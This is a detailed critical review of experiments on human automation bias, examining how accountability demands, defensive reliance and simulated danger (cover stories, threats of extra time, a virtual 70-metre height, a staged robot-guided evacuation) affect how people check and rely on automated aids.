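Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that expecting to be held accountable for accuracy reduced automation bias among students. But in a 1998 simulator experiment from the same laboratory, experienced airline pilots who expected to justify their use of the automation did not perform significantly better than pilots who had no such expectation.

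### Telling pilots they are accountable

In the study by Mosier and colleagues, the experimenters told one group of pilots that the study would analyse pilots' performance in heavily automated cockpits. They said they would monitor and evaluate how each pilot used the automated systems, then ask the pilot to justify that performance in an interview. They told the other group only that the study concerned the pilot's role in such cockpits, and that they could not record anyone's performance because their data-collection computer had broken down. While these pilots were in the room, the experimenters switched off the monitors at their observation station and pointed the video camera away from the pilots.

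The contrast between conditions was about as sharp as a simulator experiment allows, but it had no significant effect. However, pilots who reported a stronger sense of accountability on the debriefing questionnaire were more likely to double-check the automation against other cues, and they made fewer omission errors.

Like the similar pattern that Burdick and colleagues reported in 1996, this correlation does not show that feeling accountable changed what people did. Pilots who remembered checking may have rated themselves as more accountable afterwards. Experience could also explain the pattern. More experienced pilots in the same experiment showed more automation bias, and if they also felt less accountable, perhaps because they were more confident, the correlation would appear even if feeling accountable had no effect. Chance is another possible explanation, because the researchers found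 the pattern in follow-up analyses, where chance findings are more likely than in a planned comparison.

Feeling accountable may make pilots check more, even though the instruction that strengthened the feeling had no significant effect on checking. If it does, the instruction should have increased checking, but the increase could have been too small to detect. Suppose the instruction raised the share of pilots who felt accountable from 50 to 70 per cent, and feeling accountable raised a pilot's detection rate for failures by 20 percentage points. The instruction would then raise the average detection rate by only 4 points. If pilots' detection rates had a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment would need about 600 pilots in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that increase.

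Mosier and colleagues conclude that accountability has to be internalised rather than imposed. They recommend that airlines support it through their culture, and teach pilots which indicators to check and where to find them. The training may well be useful, but the experiment does not show that an airline could make pilots feel accountable, or that pilots who came to feel that way would check more.

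The pilots' faulty memories are a further problem for any scheme that relies on interviews. When they described how they had made their decisions, they tended to remember cues they had expected to see but that had not been present. A pilot with such a "phantom memory" could sincerely give an interviewer a good justification for a decision made without checking. The interviewer would need a recording of the instruments to discover that the memory was false.

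### Whether professionals already feel accountable

Airline pilots may already feel accountable when they enter a study, because their employers test them regularly and another pilot usually sits beside them at work. An interview with a researcher might add little to this, whereas students have no reason to feel accountable for their flying until an experimenter gives them one. That would explain why the students changed their behaviour and the pilots did not.

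The simplest form of this explanation, that all the pilots already felt as accountable as they could, does not fit their questionnaire answers, which varied enough to predict who checked. Professional habits also did not protect the pilots in the trials that Aviation Today reported, nearly all of whom shut down an engine because of a false fire message.

More plausibly, pilots differ in how accountable they feel, but these differences have become set over years of work, and a few sentences from an experimenter cannot shift them. This fits both the correlation and the lack of a significant effect from the instruction. If so, the same instruction should affect trainees more than captains.

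The pilots in the comparison group may also have doubted the story about the broken computer. According to Kupfer and colleagues, the researchers who ran the student experiment found it difficult to manipulate responsibility because people expect an experimenter to evaluate them. If the comparison pilots still suspected that someone was judging them, the experiment compared strong accountability with weaker accountability, rather than with none.

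### Participants who think nothing counts

Telling people that a fault has prevented data collection makes the lack of accountability more convincing, but it also implies that the session is worthless to the researcher. Wilkins used this method in an experiment on cooperation with automation. Its 40 participants each managed a simulated hospital for 16 minutes while a computer agent managed another. Treating a patient required a nurse and either a doctor or a surgeon, and each treated patient earned one point. Participants could lend staff to the agent, which shared its own staff about as generously as they did.

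Half of the participants read on a training slide that an expert would interview them afterwards and ask them to justify their strategies. The other half heard that a hard-drive fault had stopped data collection, and an unplugged drive lay beside the computer to support the story.

| Average per participant | Expected an interview | Told no data were collected |
|---|---|---|
| Staff shared with the agent | 13.90 | 9.25 |
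| Patients treated by the agent | 57.95 | 53.20 |
| Patients treated by the participant | 79.60 | 82.60 |
| Patients treated in both hospitals | 137.55 | 135.80 |

Participants who expected an interview shared significantly more staff with the agent, so the agent treated more patients and the participants treated fewer. The combined total rose by only 1.75 patients (95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.9 fewer to 5.4 more). Wilkins interprets the sharing as greater engagement with the whole system. But the participants' stated goal was to treat as many patients as possible, and the experiment does not show that accountability helped them do so.

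It is also unclear whether accountability caused the sharing. Participants who thought nobody was recording the session may have treated it as a game and played for their own score, which they could see on the screen. An experimenter could add a third group that knows the computer is recording its performance but does not expect an interview. Comparing this group with the interview group would show the effect of accountability, and comparing it with the unrecorded group would show the effect of taking part in a session that counts.

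The participants who heard about the fault still worked hard. They treated more patients in their own hospitals than the interview group did, their scores varied little, and they reported about as much effort. If the story influenced them, it probably changed their goals.

The experiment with pilots had the same flaw, since the accountable pilots both expected an interview and believed that their session counted. The flaw matters less there because even the two together made no significant difference.

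We can also learn little about over-reliance from Wilkins's results, because the agent gave no advice and the participants had no automation failures to catch. Lending staff to an agent that returns favours is a form of reliance, though, and the participants who expected an interview relied on the automation more in that sense.

### Whether responsibility amounts to accountability

Kupfer and colleagues measured verification more directly by recording which pages participants opened. They asked 93 people, most of them students, to act as personnel managers and choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants' suitability. For each job, it overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it did not recognise. Participants could discover these errors only by opening pages behind the summary screen.

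All participants read a description of the dashboard, and two of the three groups read something more:

- The responsibility group read that European data protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision. They therefore had to verify the ratings, and the selection was their responsibility. Afterwards they would answer questions about their reasoning.
- The warned group read that an AI system had produced the ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding.

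For the first job, the warned group opened an average of 15.2 detailed pages, the responsibility group 10.5 and the control group 8.3. Only the warned group differed significantly from the control group. For the second job, the warning significantly increased only the reading of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, and the responsibility text again had no significant effect.

These results do not show that the responsibility text was useless. For the first job, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its effect runs from 3.9 fewer pages to 8.2 more, which includes the warning's effect of 6.9 more pages. A direct comparison of the two groups does not clearly favour the warning either. Their averages and standard deviations give a t statistic of about 1.8, just below the usual significance threshold of about 2.

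The responsibility group expected to answer questions about its reasoning, so the result is also hard to dismiss as a test of responsibility alone. But the instructions did not name anyone who would judge the answers, and participants might have expected an ordinary questionnaire, whereas the pilots expected a formal interview with people who had been watching them. The responsibility group was therefore accountable, but probably only weakly. Its results are modest evidence that a brief announcement of this kind has little effect.

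Kupfer and colleagues suggest that performance improves when people are responsible for the decision process, but not when they are responsible for the outcome. This explanation does not fit their instructions well, because questions about reasoning concern the process.

Their manipulation check does not establish how responsible participants felt. Participants rated their agreement with a statement that they had checked the dashboard because data protection law made them feel responsible. The responsibility group scored 3.50 out of 5 and the control group 2.64. Only the responsibility group had read about that law, so the control group had little reason to agree, however responsible they felt. The statement also combined feeling responsible with having checked the dashboard.

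Wilkins asked how prepared participants felt to justify their decisions to an interviewer. Those who expected an interview averaged 5.55 out of 7 and the others 5.95, a difference that could be due to chance. These answers do not show whether the announcement of an interview worked, because a person who expects a difficult interview may feel less prepared than one who knows that no records exist to contradict them. It would be better to ask participants how likely they thought it was that someone would ask them to explain their decisions, and how much that mattered to them.

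### Accountability and the failure rate

A warning may encourage checking more than responsibility does because it raises the failure rate that people expect, which is p in the inequality for deciding when to check. Accountability instead raises L, the loss from a missed failure. The responsibility text included an order to verify the ratings but no mention that they could be wrong, so participants may have seen little to gain from checking.

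Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, varied both accountability and the reliability of an automated aid, which was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Fifty-two students performed a simulated combat identification task. In real combat, errors could mean firing on one's own side or failing to identify an enemy. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but accountability eliminated this difference.

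The inequality predicts a pattern like this. With g and k fixed, a given increase in L adds twice as much to the value of a check when the aid fails 40 per cent of the time as when it fails 20 per cent. Accountable students should therefore have increased their checking most when they had the less reliable aid.

However, accountability could also close the gap by making students ignore the aid. Suppose students working alone make errors 30 per cent of the time. If they always follow the aid, their error rate is 40 per cent with the poorer version and 20 per cent with the better one. If accountability makes them ignore it, their error rate is 30 per cent with either. The gap disappears, but the students with the better aid now do worse. A reader needs the error rates of all four groups to tell this apart from better checking.

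The groups were also small, with 13 students in each if Shah and Bliss divided them evenly. A comparison of groups this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.1 standard deviations or larger. So accountable students could have made noticeably more errors with the poorer aid without the difference reaching significance.

Even if accountability did improve checking, the benefit may not carry over to equipment that rarely fails, because the same increase in L adds far less to the value of a check there.

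### Following the aid because it is easier to defend

Accountability could also increase reliance. A doctor who makes a mistake by following diagnostic software can blame the software, but not if the mistake came from overruling it. Defensive reliance means following an aid because that choice will be easier to justify. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, mentions that people may over-rely on AI to avoid responsibility, but does not test the idea. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) warned designers about ethical pitfalls involving automation and accountability in military settings.

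The incentive can be written as a simple rule. Let q be the person's estimate of the chance that the aid is wrong. Let F be the blame for following wrong advice, and O the blame for overruling good advice. If correct decisions bring no blame, overruling the aid is the safer choice when

q × F > (1 − q) × O

or, rearranged, when q > O/(F + O).

If following bad advice and overruling good advice bring equal blame, people should overrule the aid whenever they think it more likely wrong than right. If overruling good advice brings four times as much blame as following bad advice, they should overrule the aid only when they are more than 80 per cent sure that it is wrong. Someone who is 70 per cent sure would then follow the aid despite thinking it is probably wrong.

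*Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) tested how the purpose of a decision affects the use of advice. The researchers paid 410 online workers $1 each to imagine owning a house and estimate its value. Some were told to use the estimate to decide whether to sell, which the researchers call an operating decision. Others had to report it on a small business loan application, where a lender would scrutinise it.

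Participants saw photographs, details of the house and the prices of similar properties. They made a first estimate, received advice from either an algorithm or an estate agent, and then made a final estimate. The advice was always 6 per cent below their first estimate. Aghazadeh and colleagues measured how far each participant moved towards it:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate)/(first estimate − advice)

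A weight of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely. Some participants also learned that 90 per cent of the adviser's valuations came within $5,000 of the sale price.

| Average weight of advice | No accuracy rate given | Accuracy rate given |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, deciding whether to sell | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Algorithm, reporting to a lender | 0.72 | 0.70 |
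| Estate agent, reporting to a lender | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Participants who were given no accuracy rate put more weight on the algorithm's advice when reporting to a lender. Someone who first valued the house at $300,000 would receive advice of $282,000. At the average weights, they would settle on about $290,500 when deciding whether to sell and about $287,000 when filling in the loan application.

This result fits defensive reliance, although Aghazadeh and colleagues did not predict it. They expected that when people were reporting to someone else, an accuracy rate would increase reliance on an algorithm less than reliance on a human adviser. They suggest that people value objectivity in reports and consider algorithms less biased than humans.

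Caution is another possible explanation, but the results for the estate agent count against it. The advice was always lower than the participant's own figure, and a low figure is less likely to look inflated on a loan application. Caution should therefore have increased the weight of the estate agent's advice too, since it was just as low. That weight was 0.58 for the loan and, judging from the average for both advisers, about 0.57 for the sale. The algorithm seems to have had a particular appeal, although a rough calculation gives a t statistic of only about 1.9 for the difference between the change in its weight and the change in the estate agent's.

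The algorithm's advantage in the loan task disappeared once participants knew how often each adviser was right. Telling them the accuracy rate increased the weight they gave the estate agent's advice from 0.58 to 0.79, but did not increase the weight they gave the algorithm's. Aghazadeh and colleagues argue that people forgive imperfection more readily in humans than in algorithms, and that having to report to someone draws attention to that imperfection. If the participants wanted protection from criticism, a professional with a good record apparently offered at least as much as software did.

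In a second experiment, Aghazadeh and colleagues examined the appeal of objectivity by asking 101 people to value a house for a loan application. They told some to aim for an objective estimate and others to aim for an accurate one, then let them choose a human or an algorithm as their adviser. Of those who aimed for objectivity, 54 per cent chose the algorithm, compared with 37 per cent of those who aimed for accuracy. The evidence is weak, since the difference in how strongly the groups preferred the algorithm would just miss significance in an ordinary two-tailed test. Participants thought that humans were more prone to bias and algorithms more prone to error, so someone who wants to appear impartial may choose an algorithm even if they think it is more likely to be wrong.

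Neither experiment shows how people behave when a real person will review their work. The lender was imaginary, and participants in the main experiment reported only slightly more concern about justifying their use of the advice when reporting to the lender (3.82 out of 7, compared with 3.44). The main experiment also cannot measure over-reliance, because the advice depended on each participant's first guess and not on the value of the house. Moving towards the advice could therefore make an estimate better or worse.

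### Comparing the demands

The experiments with pilots, hospital managers, personnel selectors and house owners differed in who would hear the justification and what it would cover.

| | Audience | What participants expected to justify | Manipulation check | Effect of the demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots (Mosier and colleagues) | Experimenters, in an interview | Performance and strategies in using the automation | Felt accountability, on a questionnaire after flying | No significant change in performance |
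| Simulated hospital (Wilkins) | An expert, in an interview | Strategies | No difference in how prepared participants felt | More sharing, no clear gain in patients treated |
| Personnel selection (Kupfer and colleagues) | Nobody named | Reasoning behind the choice | More agreement that responsibility led to checking | No significant change in verification |
| House valuation (Aghazadeh and colleagues) | An imaginary lender | A figure on a loan application | Slightly more concern about justification | More reliance on an algorithm of unstated accuracy |

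In all four studies, participants learned that they would be held accountable before they made their decisions, as Lerner and Tetlock recommend, so timing cannot explain why the results differed. Whether participants had to answer for their process or their outcome does not explain it well either. The pilots and the personnel selectors both expected questions about how they had worked, which should have encouraged careful thought, yet neither group clearly improved.

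What people think their audience wants may matter more. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite a study by Wilks in which auditors who knew their supervisor's preference were more likely to provide evidence supporting it. Participants in the house experiment could guess that a lender would want an unbiased figure, and an algorithm was a convenient way to supply one. The pilots knew that the experimenters were interested in their use of automation, but not whether they would be criticised for using it too much or too little.

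People also need evidence to defend overruling the aid. The students in the accountability experiment probably had gauges they knew to be accurate, so a student who overruled the aid because of a gauge had an excellent defence. The house owners had only a few comparable sales and their own guess, so the algorithm may have seemed the strongest evidence. Accountability would then reduce reliance among the students and increase it among the house owners, as the results suggest. It should also have increased checking among the personnel selectors, who could read the applicants' records, but the experiment did not detect an increase.

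An experimenter could test the explanation by giving everyone the same aid and varying the quality of the other evidence and whether participants expect an interview. If people rely on the aid defensively, expecting an interview should make them follow it less when a trustworthy gauge contradicts it and more when the other evidence is ambiguous. If accountability simply makes people more careful, they should examine the evidence more closely in both cases, but not generally follow the aid more when the other evidence is ambiguous.

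The same reasoning applies to reviews at work. Suppose a hospital asks doctors to explain every decision to overrule its diagnostic software, but never asks why they followed the software's advice. Following wrong advice then brings no blame (F = 0), and a doctor who cares only about avoiding blame will never overrule the software. The hospital would raise F above zero if it also reviewed a random sample of accepted recommendations.

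## Simulated danger, cover stories and threats of extra time

A doctor who could face an awkward review and a pilot who could die in a crash both have a reason to check the automation. Experimenters cannot expose participants to a loss as serious as the pilot's, so some have tried to imitate it. They describe danger in a cover story, threaten to keep participants in the laboratory for longer, or stage a danger that they can see and hear.

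With each method, the experimenter tries to raise situational risk, the probability of a bad outcome in the task multiplied by its severity. A 2 per cent chance of losing 100 points and a 4 per cent chance of losing 50 carry the same risk. To vary the stakes alone, the experimenter has to change the severity, because making automation failures more likely also makes the automation a worse guide.

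Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker distinguish situational risk, which is present whether or not someone uses an aid, from relational risk, which comes from depending on that particular aid. An icy road makes a drive more dangerous with or without navigation software, while outdated maps make the software riskier to follow. In the few studies they reviewed, situational risk affected how people used automation, and people who perceived more relational risk trusted it much less.

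### Danger in a cover story

The easiest way to raise the stakes is to tell participants that a mistake would put someone in danger. Perkins and colleagues (2010) did so in a route-planning task with an automated aid that recommended decisions. They varied the driving hazards in the story, and participants relied on the aid less when the hazards were worse.

In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation* (Lyons and Stokes, 2011), 40 participants chose routes for a military convoy, with advice from a human aid and information from an automated map. Three versions of the story gave the routes a low, moderate or high potential for attack. Participants followed the human less when the risk was high, which Lyons and Stokes interpret as greater reliance on the map. Participants' stated intentions to rely on the human or the map did not differ.

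This result is hard to interpret because the human aid proposed a route without giving reasons, and in the high-risk version his route always contradicted the record of previous attacks. Participants who rejected his route may have been following the only evidence they had, and might have done the same if another person had shown them that record on paper.

Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (2016), in *In Automation We Trust*, describe a real conflict between human and automated advice with lives at stake. In 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide, and their automated systems instructed one pilot to descend and the other to climb. The first pilot obeyed, but the second followed an air traffic controller who had told him to descend, and the planes collided.

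Pearson and colleagues gave the convoy task to 126 students in an online survey. Each student made one decision, in which the map favoured one route and an intelligence officer in a video recommended another. Students who rated the situation as riskier also reported more trust in the officer, by about a fifth of a standard deviation for each extra point on a five-point risk question. Trust in the map was unrelated to perceived risk.

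This finding and the earlier experiment's can both be right, although Pearson and colleagues present them as a direct contrast. Lyons and Stokes recorded choices, while Pearson and colleagues analysed trust attitudes. Pearson and colleagues also did not vary the danger. Every student read about the same mission and rated its risk after choosing a route, so the ratings reflect differences between students. Taking the officer's warning seriously might have led a student both to trust him and to consider the mission dangerous.

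The effect of a story also depends on participants' backgrounds. In *Leading the Convoy*, military participants perceived the convoy task differently from civilians and made different decisions. Students have to imagine what an ambush would be like, and some may make little effort to do so.

In Skitka's scenario studies, students knew how reliable the computer and the gauges were. The results help explain why danger can make people rely on automation either more or less. In the aircraft scenario, the computer indicated a fire in one engine and the gauges indicated a fire in the other. The nearest airport was either close or far, which changed how bad it would be to shut down the wrong engine. The distance did not affect which source the 70 students followed.

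Distance did not affect which source students chose, and it should not have, because shutting down the wrong engine was equally bad whichever source had misled the pilot. The more reliable source was the sensible choice at any distance, and students usually chose it.

In the other two scenarios, one source recommended acting and the other indicated that nothing was wrong. The 69 students in the car study had to decide whether to stop because of a possible engine fault. In a safe neighbourhood, they tended to stop, whether the warning came from the computer or the gauges. In a dangerous one, where stopping was also risky, they showed no preference. The 61 students in the nuclear study had to decide whether to shut down a reactor that might be overheating. They chose to shut it down just over two-thirds of the time, again whichever source recommended it. This preference was stronger when wrongly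 keeping the reactor running could release radioactivity.

The rule for defensive reliance fits this pattern if costs take the place of blame. With M as the cost of leaving an overheating reactor running and S as the cost of a needless shutdown, shutting down is the better choice when

chance of overheating > S/(M + S)

Suppose the computer, which is right 80 per cent of the time, reports overheating, while the gauges, which are right 90 per cent of the time, show normal readings. If overheating was as likely as not beforehand and the two sources err independently, the chance that the reactor is overheating is about 31 per cent. If missing real overheating is as bad as shutting down needlessly, the operator should shut down only when that chance exceeds 50 per cent, so here the operator should follow the gauges and leave the reactor running. If a leak makes missing real overheating three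 times as bad as a needless shutdown, the threshold falls to 25 per cent, and the operator should follow the computer and shut down. If instead the computer is right 90 per cent of the time and reports normal readings, while the gauges are right 80 per cent of the time and show overheating, the same increase in danger should turn the operator away from the computer. A researcher who used only one of these versions could conclude that danger increases reliance on automation, or that it reduces it, depending on the version.

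Across all choices in each study, students on average favoured neither the computer nor the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), they averaged 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. Because nobody had to look at a gauge, higher stakes could change only which source students followed.

People may also prefer that a human make a decision when its consequences are serious. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm, often one more reliable than a human expert. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (2023), Filiz, Judek and colleagues changed how they described a decision and found that aversion was more frequent when the described consequences were more serious. They call this the tragedy of algorithm aversion, because people reduced their chance of success in the decisions that mattered most.

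As with the two engines, higher stakes were not a good reason to switch. An algorithm that is right 70 per cent of the time is a better adviser than an expert who is right 60 per cent of the time, whether a mistake would spoil an evening or kill a patient. People may have doubted that the algorithm was better, or felt that humans should make some decisions even when an algorithm is more accurate. If the second reason explains their choice, the experiment is a weaker guide to cockpits and control rooms, where people accepted automation in serious matters long ago.

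### Threats of extra time

A cover story leaves participants with nothing to lose, so some experimenters have told them that they will have to stay longer if they do badly. Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, report an experiment in which half of the 88 participants received this threat, with no extra compensation for the added time. Participants performed a flight task while responding to an alarm system that was right 90 per cent of the time in one part of the session and 60 per cent in another. Its errors were mainly false alarms for some participants and mainly misses for others.

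The experiment measured compliance, which meant acting when the alarm signalled a problem, and reliance in the narrower sense used by alarm researchers, which meant taking no action while the alarm was silent. The false-alarm rate affected only compliance, and the miss rate affected only this narrower kind of reliance.

The researchers used mediation analysis to examine whether trust attitude explained these effects. The method multiplies the change in trust when the alarm becomes more reliable by the change in behaviour that goes with each point of trust. For example, if participants rate the better alarm 2 points higher, and each point goes with 4 percentage points more compliance, trust accounts for 8 percentage points of the effect. If trust does not affect what people do, the product is zero.

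Trust partly mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but only in the group that had received the threat. The relevant aspect of trust was participants' view of what the alarm was for. In Chancey (2016), *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, the dissertation that describes the same design, misses did not affect behaviour through any aspect of trust.

This fits the argument that trust requires vulnerability, since people with nothing to lose can obey an alarm they doubt. However, the finding concerns why people complied and does not show that the threat made anyone comply less. It also rests on small groups, with about 22 people per combination of threat and error type if the researchers divided them evenly. With groups this small, finding a path in one but not the other is weak evidence that they differ. Participants who had already obeyed the alarm many times may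 also have reported a level of trust that matched their behavior.

Hoesterey and Onnasch, psychologists who study risk in work with automation, add that trust did not explain compliance in experiments without a threat. One of their examples is Wiczorek and Manzey's 2010 alarm experiment, but participants in that study were working for a bonus determined by a payoff matrix. Either the bonus was too small to make them feel vulnerable, or trust can fail to guide behaviour even when people have something to lose.

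Sato and colleagues (2020) threatened half of their 40 participants with having to repeat the experiment. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while monitoring four gauges. A light warned them of gauge malfunctions, but 30 per cent of its warnings were false. The threat had no clear overall effect on trust, errors, response times or eye movements, but it did change how trust varied with the difficulty of the tracking task.

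| Average trust in the warning system's performance | Easier tracking | Harder tracking |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| Threat of a repeat | 45.2 | 48.5 |

Under the threat, trust rose slightly with harder tracking, whereas Sato and colleagues had expected a smaller drop. The data were 4.6 times as likely under a statistical model that included this reversal as under one that left it out, which is moderate evidence for it. The label "high workload" also overstates the demands of the harder version, since participants rated the two versions as almost equally demanding (51.7 and 49.8 on a scale from 6 to 126).

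The lack of an overall effect does not show that the threat was ineffective. For trust in the system's performance, the evidence favoured no effect by only about 1.7 to 1, which is close to no evidence either way. The task also gave participants few opportunities to over-rely on the warning light. The light never missed a malfunction, so they could not make omission errors. It also did not identify the faulty gauge, so they had to look at the gauges to respond.

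A threat of extra time may be a smaller stake than it sounds. The experiment had two 20-minute blocks, so a repeat would have taken at least 40 minutes, but a single mistake would not have triggered one. If one missed event raises the chance of a repeat by 2 percentage points, it adds 48 seconds to the participant's expected time. At the failure rate in Skitka's monitoring task, a two-second check was worthwhile only if a miss added more than about 95 seconds.

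### A virtual fall from 70 metres

Hoesterey and Onnasch wanted participants to feel physically at risk. In *Manipulating situational risk in human-automation research* (2021), they developed and tested a virtual-reality task in which people work at a height and can fall after a mistake. Working higher up had medium to large effects on subjective and objective measures of perceived risk. Earlier research had found that virtual heights provoke physical and psychological reactions similar to those at real heights.

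They then used the task to study reliance. Sixty-five participants wore headsets and played operators on another planet, where clouds of data travelled through tall masts and sometimes froze. A capsule took the participant to each frozen cloud, either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. The participant had to:

1. diagnose the atmosphere by opening readings of temperature, radiation, electricity and acidity
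2. mix and apply the right coating to protect a ramp from that atmosphere, if it needed one
3. walk along the ramp, physically crossing the laboratory floor, and reset the cloud by hand.

If the participant had chosen the wrong coating, the ramp began to crack. Participants who did not return to the capsule quickly enough fell for one and a half seconds before the scene faded to white so that nobody experienced hitting the ground.

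Thirty-one participants had information automation, which showed whether the atmosphere was abnormal and whether the cause was chemical or energetic. They had to open at least two readings to identify the exact condition. The other 34 had decision automation, which displayed a complete diagnosis and the liquids to mix. They could finish without opening any readings, but needed at least two to confirm the diagnosis. Neither aid ever failed during the study. Hoesterey and Onnasch described both as very reliable and told participants to verify the diagnosis every time for their own safety.

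Each participant completed 32 trials in blocks of four, alternating between the two heights. The main measure was the share of necessary readings that the participant opened. The decision-automation group opened more of them at 70 metres than at half a metre. The other group's checking stayed about the same, but they had little freedom to change because anyone who skipped a reading would have had to guess. The groups' responses to height differed by a statistically significant amount, though only just (p ≈ .045).

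| Average time per trial | 0.5 metres | 70 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Information automation | 54.2 seconds | 55.9 seconds |
| Decision automation | 38.7 seconds | 42.6 seconds |

Participants also took longer at the greater height. They may have walked more cautiously, but they spent longer deciding too, mainly in the decision-automation group.

The decision-automation group checked less than the other group at both heights, by 0.94 standard deviations at half a metre and 0.69 at 70 metres. On this measure, the danger reduced the difference by about a quarter, whereas Hoesterey and Onnasch had predicted no difference at 70 metres.

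Height did not change participants' stated trust in the aid. If the experimenters had used only a trust questionnaire, they would have concluded that the danger made no difference.

Because the aid was always right, the experiment could measure how much participants checked it but not whether they relied on it too much. Participants in the decision-automation group could never fall if they followed every instruction correctly, and a diagnosis could be wrong only if it differed from the aid's. Participants could not know that the aid was always right. Even 32 correct diagnoses would not have proved it, because an aid that fails 9 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting 32 in a row right. It was therefore reasonable to keep checking, but the results do not show whether the extra checking at 70 metres would have caught an error.

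The researchers also excluded three people who never verified the automation. On average, the sample verified 68 per cent of readings. These three had disregarded an instruction, but they were also the most extreme cases of the behaviour under study. They were probably in the decision-automation group, since the others could hardly do the task without readings. If so, including them would have lowered that group's average at each height by about 8 per cent of its value and widened the gap between the groups. It would also have reduced the average effect of height, because these three did not check at either height.

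### Getting used to the danger

Participants rated walking on the ramp as less risky in their last block at each height than in their first. Ratings fell more at 70 metres, perhaps because those at half a metre were already too low to fall much further. Habituation, a weakening response to repeated exposure, set in within only about 11 to 15 minutes at 70 metres, excluding breaks.

Participants' ratings may have declined because they got used to the height, which would make a fall seem less severe, or because they learned that the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, which would make a fall seem less likely. An experimenter could separate these explanations by letting some participants spend time on the high ramp before using the aid. If their ratings started low, familiarity with the height alone would explain the decline.

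At half a metre, the decision-automation group checked less and less as the session went on. At 70 metres, checking declined much less, even though the ramp had come to feel safer. The danger may mainly have stopped people from giving up a checking habit they had learned in training. Hoesterey and Onnasch expect this effect to weaken with longer exposure and suggest testing the same people over several sessions, since long periods in virtual reality are tiring.

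### A robot in a staged emergency

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged an emergency outside virtual reality. Each participant first interacted with a robot in an ordinary task and saw how it behaved. Artificial smoke and fire alarms then created a sense of urgency, and the participant had to choose whether to follow the robot's directions. People followed it even when it had been a poor guide shortly before.

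Participants' willingness to follow a poor guide is striking because anyone who has just entered a building knows at least one way out. But the experiment does not show that the danger made them more willing, because every participant faced the emergency. A group that had seen the robot perform badly and then had to choose without smoke or an alarm might have followed it just as readily, for instance because they assumed the experimenter wanted them to.

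Unlike the virtual ramp, a fire also puts people under time pressure. Participants in the capsule could study the readings for as long as they liked before stepping out, but a person in a smoky corridor may not have time to look for another exit. In the inequality for deciding when to check, the alarm raises both L, the loss from following a bad guide, and k, the loss from checking. If k rises more, people should check less as the danger grows.

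Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) later moved the emergency to a computer simulation with animated bystanders in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*. The robot directed participants one way while the crowd went another, and participants were more inclined to follow the robot when it explained its directions. The simulation did not expose participants to smoke, but it probably also frightened them less.

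### Consent and deception

Cover stories raise few ethical problems, since participants know that the convoy and the reactor are imaginary. Virtual heights require more care because the fear is real. Hoesterey and Onnasch told participants about the heights and the possible fall in the invitation and again on arrival. They screened for acrophobia, a severe fear of heights, and excluded one person who had it. They also told participants that they could remove the headset or leave at any time without penalty, and one stopped after first seeing the drop.

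These precautions also affect the results. People who dislike heights may ignore the invitation, fail the screening or leave early, so those who remain are probably calmer than average. If frightened people check more, the experiment will underestimate the effect of danger on people in general. That may matter less for comparisons with pilots, since presumably few of them fear heights.

Threats of extra time usually involve deception. Sato and colleagues threatened participants with having to repeat the experiment, but never made anyone do so and explained the threat afterwards. Such threats conflict with the right to withdraw from a study, because participants who remember they can leave have no reason to fear a longer session, and the experimenter has misled those who forget. The deception may also stop working if students warn each other.

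A staged fire poses the hardest problem, because participants cannot give informed consent to an emergency they are supposed to believe is real. They could panic or injure themselves on the way out, and those who learn that the smoke was artificial might respond more slowly to the next alarm. Georgia Tech, where the robot experiment took place, says its fire safety office supported the research. Such support can reduce the physical danger but does not solve the problem of consent.

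### Checking that participants perceived the risk

A manipulation check measures whether participants perceived the stakes as the experimenter intended. In the experiment by Sato and colleagues, the threatened group scored 44.4 on a perceived-risk questionnaire and the other group 30.0, on a scale from 5 to 60. The threat evidently raised perceived risk, but 30.0 is close to the middle of the scale, so the experiment compared fairly high perceived risk with moderate perceived risk. Participants also answered before the main task, and the threatened group may have forgotten the threat during the 40 minutes of tracking.

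Questionnaires have a further weakness when a study uses a cover story, because participants can recognise that a reactor leak would be dangerous without feeling any danger. As with accountability, researchers would do better to ask separately how likely the bad outcome seemed and how much it mattered. The virtual-height task has the advantage of objective measures, which do not depend on participants' willingness to call something risky.

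Even when a manipulation check succeeds, behaviour may not change. The threat of a repeat produced a large difference in perceived risk but no clear difference in performance. Without the questionnaire, a reader could have dismissed the result by assuming that nobody believed the threat.

### Why higher risk can raise or lower reliance

These experiments produced different results partly because they measured reliance differently. In the convoy task, participants counted as relying on automation when they studied the map's record of attacks and rejected the officer's unexplained advice. In the capsule task, participants who studied the readings before accepting the aid's diagnosis counted as relying on it less. Both groups may have turned from an unexplained recommendation to more detailed evidence as the danger increased. The reduced reliance that Perkins and colleagues found would fit this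 account if their participants had other information about the roads.

That explanation applies only when people have better evidence and time to use it. People choosing an adviser for a serious decision may have nothing to inspect, so they rely on their opinion of algorithms and experts. People in a smoky building may follow whatever lets them decide quickly. Higher situational risk makes every option more dangerous, and it reduces reliance on automation only if people think an alternative is less risky.

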